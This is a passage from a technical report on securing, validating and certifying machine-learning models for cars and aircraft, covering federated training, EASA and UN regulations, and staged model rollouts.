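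An attacker can still block updates, which Uptane lists as a threat. The car then keeps driving with a model that may have a known fault. A signature also does not show that a model behaves well. If poisoned training has planted a backdoor, the manufacturer will sign it with the rest of the model. UNECE's list includes this weakness in general terms, as software manipulated before an otherwise sound update process.

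Federated learning adds many more deliveries, because the server sends clients a new model in every round. These models need signatures too, but a key that signs automatically every few hours is harder to protect than one that people use a few times a year. A manufacturer should use different keys for training rounds and driving releases, so that an attacker who steals a training key cannot use it to change the software that controls the car.

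### The rules for cars and aircraft

UN Regulation 155 requires two approvals. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which covers a vehicle type from development until the last vehicle of that type leaves the road. The manufacturer then needs approval for each vehicle type, based on a risk assessment and tests of its security measures. The authority also tests a sample of these measures on a vehicle. Afterwards, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

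According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* identifies UN Regulation 156 as the companion regulation for software updates. The United States does not belong to the agreement under which countries apply these regulations, so they do not bind Waymo's American service.

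The regulation's standard measure against malicious messages is to verify their authenticity and integrity. A false detection from a participant with a genuine key would pass that check. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to add another measure when the listed one is insufficient, and for some kinds of falsified data it suggests comparing sources. A manufacturer that relied on signatures alone for cooperative perception would struggle to argue that it had dealt with the known attacks.

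For aircraft, the main process standard is DO-326A, whose European version, ED-202A, is identical. In *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) accepts the standard as a way to show compliance. The applicant identifies what needs protection, how an attacker could reach it and how the attack would affect safety. The applicant then weighs the severity of the effect against the difficulty of the attack, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable.

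An attacker might tamper with the network that locates a runway through a maintenance laptop that loads new parameters. This could produce a false runway position during an approach. A signature check on loading would make the attack harder. If the network ran on an airport server, the assessment would also have to cover the radio link, the server and the people with access to it.

The European standards body EUROCAE has since replaced ED-202A with *ED-202B Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), whose American equivalent is DO-326B. In *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*, Papageorgiou (2026) announced further guidance on applying both standards.

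The FAA has imposed cybersecurity requirements on individual aircraft designs since 2009, starting with the Boeing 787. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposes to make them a general rule for airliners, engines and propellers. The proposal's definition of an electronic attack excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming, so an applicant could comply without showing that a remote function would survive jamming. The function's safety case would have to cover jamming separately.

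GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not finished assessing the risks and had no defined way to monitor all such threats in real time. The report also warns that the text messages exchanged with aircraft have weak authentication, so an attacker could send a false cancellation of a clearance. An aircraft that relied on an airport server for inference would need a much better protected link.

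### Attack paths in four designs

The table's first row compares on-board computing with a fully remote design, and each of the other rows compares a design with on-board computing. Cooperative perception would add the risk of false shared data to any of the four designs, and all four need secure software updates.

| Design | Removes | Adds | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on board, with central training | Jamming, delay or alteration of remote answers that the car needs to drive | Theft of the whole model from a car | Tampering with inference moves from a shared server to individual cars or to the software release |
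| Split inference | Theft of the whole model from a car | Jamming, forced delay, false answers and reconstruction of scenes from features | Tampering with the later layers moves to a server that many cars share |
| Federated training with on-board inference | Theft of training recordings from a central store, if the maker keeps none | Updates written by an attacker and reconstruction of data from updates | Poisoned recordings stay in the cars, where engineers cannot inspect them |
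| Fully remote | Theft of the model from a car | Jamming that leaves the car unable to drive, forced delay, false commands and interception of raw sensor data at the server | Tampering with any part of inference moves to the server, while sensors and brakes remain exposed in the car |

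## Validating and approving the resulting model

The maker of a shared model has to show that it is safe even if no attacker has tampered with it. With conventional avionics software, engineers can trace each piece of source code to a written requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that this approach fails for a neural network because training sets the parameters, and nobody can trace them directly to what the system is supposed to do.

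Much of the safety argument rests on the training data. In an overview of its AI work for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and learning process. In federated learning, the developer cannot see that data. If six airlines jointly train a network to find runways in camera images and it later misses a wet runway at night, the developer cannot look up how many images of wet runways at night it was trained on, who labelled them or which airline supplied them.

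### What a regulator expects to know about the data

EASA's detailed guidance is a concept paper, whose Issue 02 dates from 2024. In it, EASA expects the applicant (the company seeking approval) to set requirements for all training and test data. Among other things, they cover:

- where each item came from and what happened to it on the way into training
- the accuracy and resolution of the data, and the quality of the labels
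- protection against corruption during storage and transmission
- completeness and representativeness
- the independence of the final test data from the data used in training

Data are complete if they cover every condition in which the system will operate, and representative if those conditions appear in the right proportions.

Issue 02 allows an applicant that buys data or uses a public dataset to treat a later stage as the data's starting point, provided it explains how the supplier managed the data before then. A group of airlines could try to rely on this allowance, but clients in federated learning, unlike ordinary suppliers, never hand over their data.

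Developers also need to be able to repeat a training run, for example to find out why a model failed. A company with all the data in its own data centre can fix the order of the images and the random numbers, then run the job again. In a federation, cars join and drop out, their computers differ, and a month later they may have deleted their recordings. Even the order in which the server adds up the updates can change the result slightly, because computers round after each addition.

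### Evidence without the recordings

A developer can recover some of this evidence without collecting the data. The simplest method is to send each client a checking program along with the model. The program can reject corrupted images, find duplicates and compare the camera's calibration with the expected values. It will probably miss a wrong label that looks plausible, such as a taxiway marked as a runway. An airline could have its own staff inspect a random sample, but a privately owned car has no one assigned to do this.

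One completeness check in EASA's guidance divides the operating conditions into cells and counts the examples in each. This suits federated learning because each client can count its own images and send the server only the total for each cell. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three airlines.

| Condition | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 4,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
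| Day, rain | 900 | 200 | 700 | 1,800 |
| Night, dry | 800 | 1,100 | 600 | 2,500 |
| Night, rain | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

With secure aggregation, the developer would see only the last column, which is enough to show that the data hardly cover rainy nights. The developer could not tell whether the 12 images come from 12 approaches or from less than half a second of one video, so clients should count approaches as well as images. The cells also cover only conditions that someone thought to list, and EASA notes that nobody could list every possible image background. As another check, its guidance describes a program that estimates whether a set of images resembles the intended operating conditions. The program needs no labels, so each client could run it locally.

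The strongest evidence comes from a test set that the developer collects, labels and keeps out of training. Keeping it out takes some care in a federation, because a client may have filmed the same runway on the same day and the developer cannot search the client's files. One solution is to reserve certain airports and dates for testing and have the checking program exclude recordings from them.

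The size of the test set limits what it can prove. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent tests, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence:

true error rate < about 3 ÷ n

If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 tests, its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it makes none in 30 tests with wheelchair users at night, the developer can only say that its error rate in that situation is probably below 1 in 10. A central test covers such rare cases worst, although they are a main reason for using a fleet's data.

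Clients can extend the test with data they kept out of training. The server sends them the finished model, and they return the number of correct and missed detections for each condition. Landau and colleagues used a similar method to choose between airlines' models. Such testing requires correct labels, which cars usually lack.

The server can also log each round's starting model, participating clients, client software versions and result. Storing one 200-megabyte model for each of 100 rounds takes 20 gigabytes. Storing every update from 1,000 cars per round takes 20 terabytes, which is still affordable and lets the developer recalculate any round without a suspect car. That car's effect on later rounds is harder to undo, because other cars will have trained on a model it helped to change. With secure aggregation, the log can hold only the sums of the cars' updates. The developer cannot use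 any server log to repeat the training done inside the cars.

All these methods work much better with six airlines than with 100,000 cars. An airline can freeze its dataset, record a hash of every file, keep the files for as long as the model is in service and let an auditor inspect them on its premises. This would come close to meeting EASA's data requirements if the regulator accepted inspections at six sites instead of requiring the applicant to hold the data.

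### Assurance levels in aviation

The amount of evidence an aircraft system needs depends on the consequences of a failure. Engineers express this as a development assurance level (DAL).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew that can barely cope |
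| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, or inconvenience for passengers |
| E | No effect on safety |

The same runway network could have different levels in different aircraft. A failure might be minor or major if the network only draws a box on a display while the pilots watch the runway themselves, but it could be catastrophic if the network guides an automatic landing in fog.

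For machine learning, EASA adds learning assurance to the usual development process. This is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. EASA draws the process as a W made of two V-shaped cycles. In the first, the developer sets requirements, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it. In the second, the developer turns the model into software for the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

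EASA does not yet have enough experience with these methods to accept them for the most critical functions. Under Issue 02, it will initially exclude levels A and B for supervised learning, which uses labelled training data. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D.

As of August 2025, the draft standard from EUROCAE and SAE (ED-324/ARP6983) covered only supervised models that learn offline and do not adapt in service. It had the same upper limit for aircraft, level C, but went one level higher than Issue 02 allows for air traffic control software on the ground. The draft did not cover information security, so a developer would need other guidance on poisoned clients.

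### Where the rules stand

These limits are still provisional. In November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about the proposal, EASA says it does not currently permit learning during operation in certified environments. Learning should take place offline, and new versions should go through a controlled, documented change process. Models would then be monitored in service for any decline in performance.

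EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more highly automated systems. In early December, EASA still described it as a proposal. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, which can happen in a simulator before release, so its inclusion in the guidance does not imply that aircraft may learn in flight.

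A second NPA is supposed to apply the general rules to each branch of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that it was due in 2026. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list it at the end of May, and the agency's September overview of recent work does not include it. Ryan's (2026) *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that month that the agency was moving towards such requirements.

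ED-324 is also behind schedule. The committee had planned to publish it in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

These rules could in principle accommodate federated learning if it is used offline to develop a model. The six airlines could train for 100 rounds, stop, freeze the parameters and submit that version with its test results. Another 100 rounds would produce a new version, which would have to go through the change process. An aircraft that adjusted its own parameters in flight would fall outside the rules. Personalised models fit the rules poorly because each airline's version would need its own evidence.

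The airlines could start with a less critical use on the ground, such as engine-life prediction. EASA's overview suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does if people rely on it unchecked. A model that only suggests extra inspections should therefore be easier to introduce than one that lets an airline skip them.

### Checking that the aircraft runs the same model

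The second half of the W is necessary because a model can change slightly when it moves from the training computer to the aircraft. The on-board processor may round numbers differently, add them in another order or approximate mathematical functions differently. Showing that the model keeps its verified properties despite these changes is called semantics preservation.

A developer could repeat every test on the aircraft's computer or try to reproduce each calculation down to the last bit, but both are laborious. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose to limit the difference between the two versions instead. For the largest error, the reasoning is simple:

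largest error on board ≤ largest error of the trained model + largest difference between the two versions

The test used two helicopter models, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that calculates the loads on it. The weight model may have an error of at most 1.0 on its output scale. Its largest error after training was 0.55, so the on-board version may differ from the trained model by up to about 0.45. Other accuracy measures allow smaller differences, and the strictest limit is 0.008. For the load model, the strictest limit is 0.015.

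| Number format | Largest difference, weight model | Largest difference, load model |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | 0.01 (fails) |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 0.02 (fails) | 0.01 (fails) |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 (fails) | 0.03 (fails) |
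| 10-bit integer | 0.03 (fails) | 0.1 (fails) |

On the embedded processor, the difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. The less precise formats ran only on an ordinary Intel server. Valot and colleagues count the two differences of 0.01 as failures, although both rounded figures are below the limit of 0.015.

The results are strong evidence that the versions match, but they don't prove it, because an input outside the 4,288 tested for the weight model and the 2,000 tested for the load model could produce a larger difference. Valot and colleagues leave a mathematical proof of the limit to future research.

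The method is particularly useful for federated learning because comparing the two versions requires only inputs, so the developer needs neither labels nor the clients' recordings. The developer still needs labelled test data to show that the trained model was accurate.

### A safety net for collision avoidance

For some functions, a developer can check every possible input. ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, looks up its advice to pilots in tables that need at least 4 gigabytes of memory. A current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space, but a network that gets even a few entries wrong could steer an aircraft towards another.

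In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) correct the network's errors with a small lookup table. They run the network on every combination of inputs in the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest combination, checks the small table first, and uses the network's answer only if it finds no entry.

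Tests of the method used simplified horizontal and vertical versions of ACAS X. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each slightly more than a million bytes.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Input combinations | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct by itself | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

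With the correction table, the system gives the right answer for every combination. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and ACAS X needs about one answer per second.

The guarantee covers only the listed combinations. Real flights also produce combinations between these, which this system rounds instead of interpolating as the original does. The test systems are also much simpler than the real ones. In the horizontal version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and a full version would have roughly 20,000 times as many combinations per network.

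The memory saving is less convincing than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with the 4 gigabytes the real system needs. Each combination leads to one of at most nine pieces of advice, which fits in a single byte. Storing the advice as a plain list would therefore take about 2 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the safety nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical safety net to about 20 MiB. The method may save more in a full-scale system, but nobody has yet built one with it.

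They argue that safety nets meet several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives by design. But wrong advice could cause a collision, so a safety assessment might put the function at assurance level A or B, which Issue 02 excludes even with a safety net.

The method also requires a list of correct answers for every possible input, and no such list exists for camera images. Even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴¹ possible versions. If a complete list exists, the developer already has all the data and gains nothing from federated training. Developers of runway or pedestrian detectors therefore have to rely on testing, monitoring in operation and a local fallback. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, recommends more research on real-time monitoring and new standards specific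 to AI.

### Approving a model for cars

The closest equivalent to learning assurance for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. Following this guidance does not by itself give a carmaker legal approval. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system not recognising an overturned lorry.

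ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for datasets, from setting requirements to maintaining the data after release. It also calls for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A carmaker that uses federated learning would have the same difficulty here as an aviation applicant.

UN Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to have a certified management system for software updates. The manufacturer must know which software each vehicle runs, confirm that an update is compatible with the vehicles receiving it, and assess whether the update affects safety or anything the authority has approved. For example, if a new detector changes how an approved emergency braking system behaves, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing the update.

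The regulation also requires a car to restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. A manufacturer needs a separate plan for a model that installs correctly but drives worse than the one it replaced.

UN rules for automated driving began with Regulation 157, in force since 2021, which covers only systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 kilometres per hour. The broader draft regulation that SAE commented on in 2026 would require an audited safety management system, a safety case (an argument supported by evidence), tests on tracks and roads, and reports on vehicles in service. A federated model could go through this process, but the manufacturer would have to take responsibility for training data it had never seen.

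### A staged release

A carmaker can limit the damage from an undetected fault by releasing a new model in stages. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 cars uses version 41 of a detector, and federated training has produced version 42.

1. **Test.** Engineers freeze version 42 and compare it with version 41 on the central test set, with separate pass marks for conditions such as night, snow and partly hidden cyclists. They also run it in simulation and on the car's own type of computer.
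2. **Silent trial.** Version 42 runs on 1,000 cars and records its results, while version 41 continues to control them.
3. **Limited rollout.** Version 42 takes control in 1 percent of the fleet, then 10 percent, then all of it. Each step has a minimum duration and limits set in advance.
4. **Rollback.** If the new model exceeds a limit, the cars return to the last approved one.

If each car in the silent trial drives for an hour a day, the trial produces 28,000 hours of driving in four weeks. If the versions disagreed about something important once every ten hours, engineers would have 2,800 scenes to examine. A closer view of the object can settle some of these disagreements, but for others the company may have to upload a short clip.

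A silent trial cannot show how the car would behave after one of version 42's mistakes, because version 42 never steers. The trial also needs spare computing power so that the silent model does not delay the active one. Airlines could run a similar trial on ordinary flights, although they would need approval to install the equipment.

The first cars in the limited rollout should include some that drive in snow, at night and with older cameras. They should also be spread over several cities, so that a fault does not stop them all on the same streets.

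Even then, serious events may be too rare to measure. If 1,000 cars each drive 40 kilometres a day for four weeks, they cover 1.12 million kilometres. If version 41 has one serious event per million kilometres and version 42 has two, the company would expect about 1.1 events from the old version and 2.2 from the new one. Stopping the rollout after three events would catch the worse model only 39 percent of the time, and would also stop a model with the same event rate as version 41 about 10 percent of the time.

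The company therefore also needs to track more frequent events. If hard braking occurs once per 1,000 kilometres, it would expect 1,120 cases, and a 10 percent increase would be clearly distinguishable from chance variation. However, hard braking is only an indirect sign of danger, because a vehicle whose detector misses pedestrians might brake less often.

Each car should keep version 41 on board so that it can roll back quickly, and it should change models only while parked. Update systems normally reject older releases, so the manufacturer may have to sign version 41's parameters again as version 43.

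Split inference complicates rollback because the two parts of the network have to match. If a car returns to the first layers of version 41 while the server still runs the later layers of version 42, the server may return wrong results for the features the car sends. The car should label its features with a version number, and the server should keep both versions running until every car has switched.

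Engineers should also restart federated training from the last good model, because the next release could contain the same fault if the server continued from version 42. The log of training rounds can help them find when the fault first appeared.
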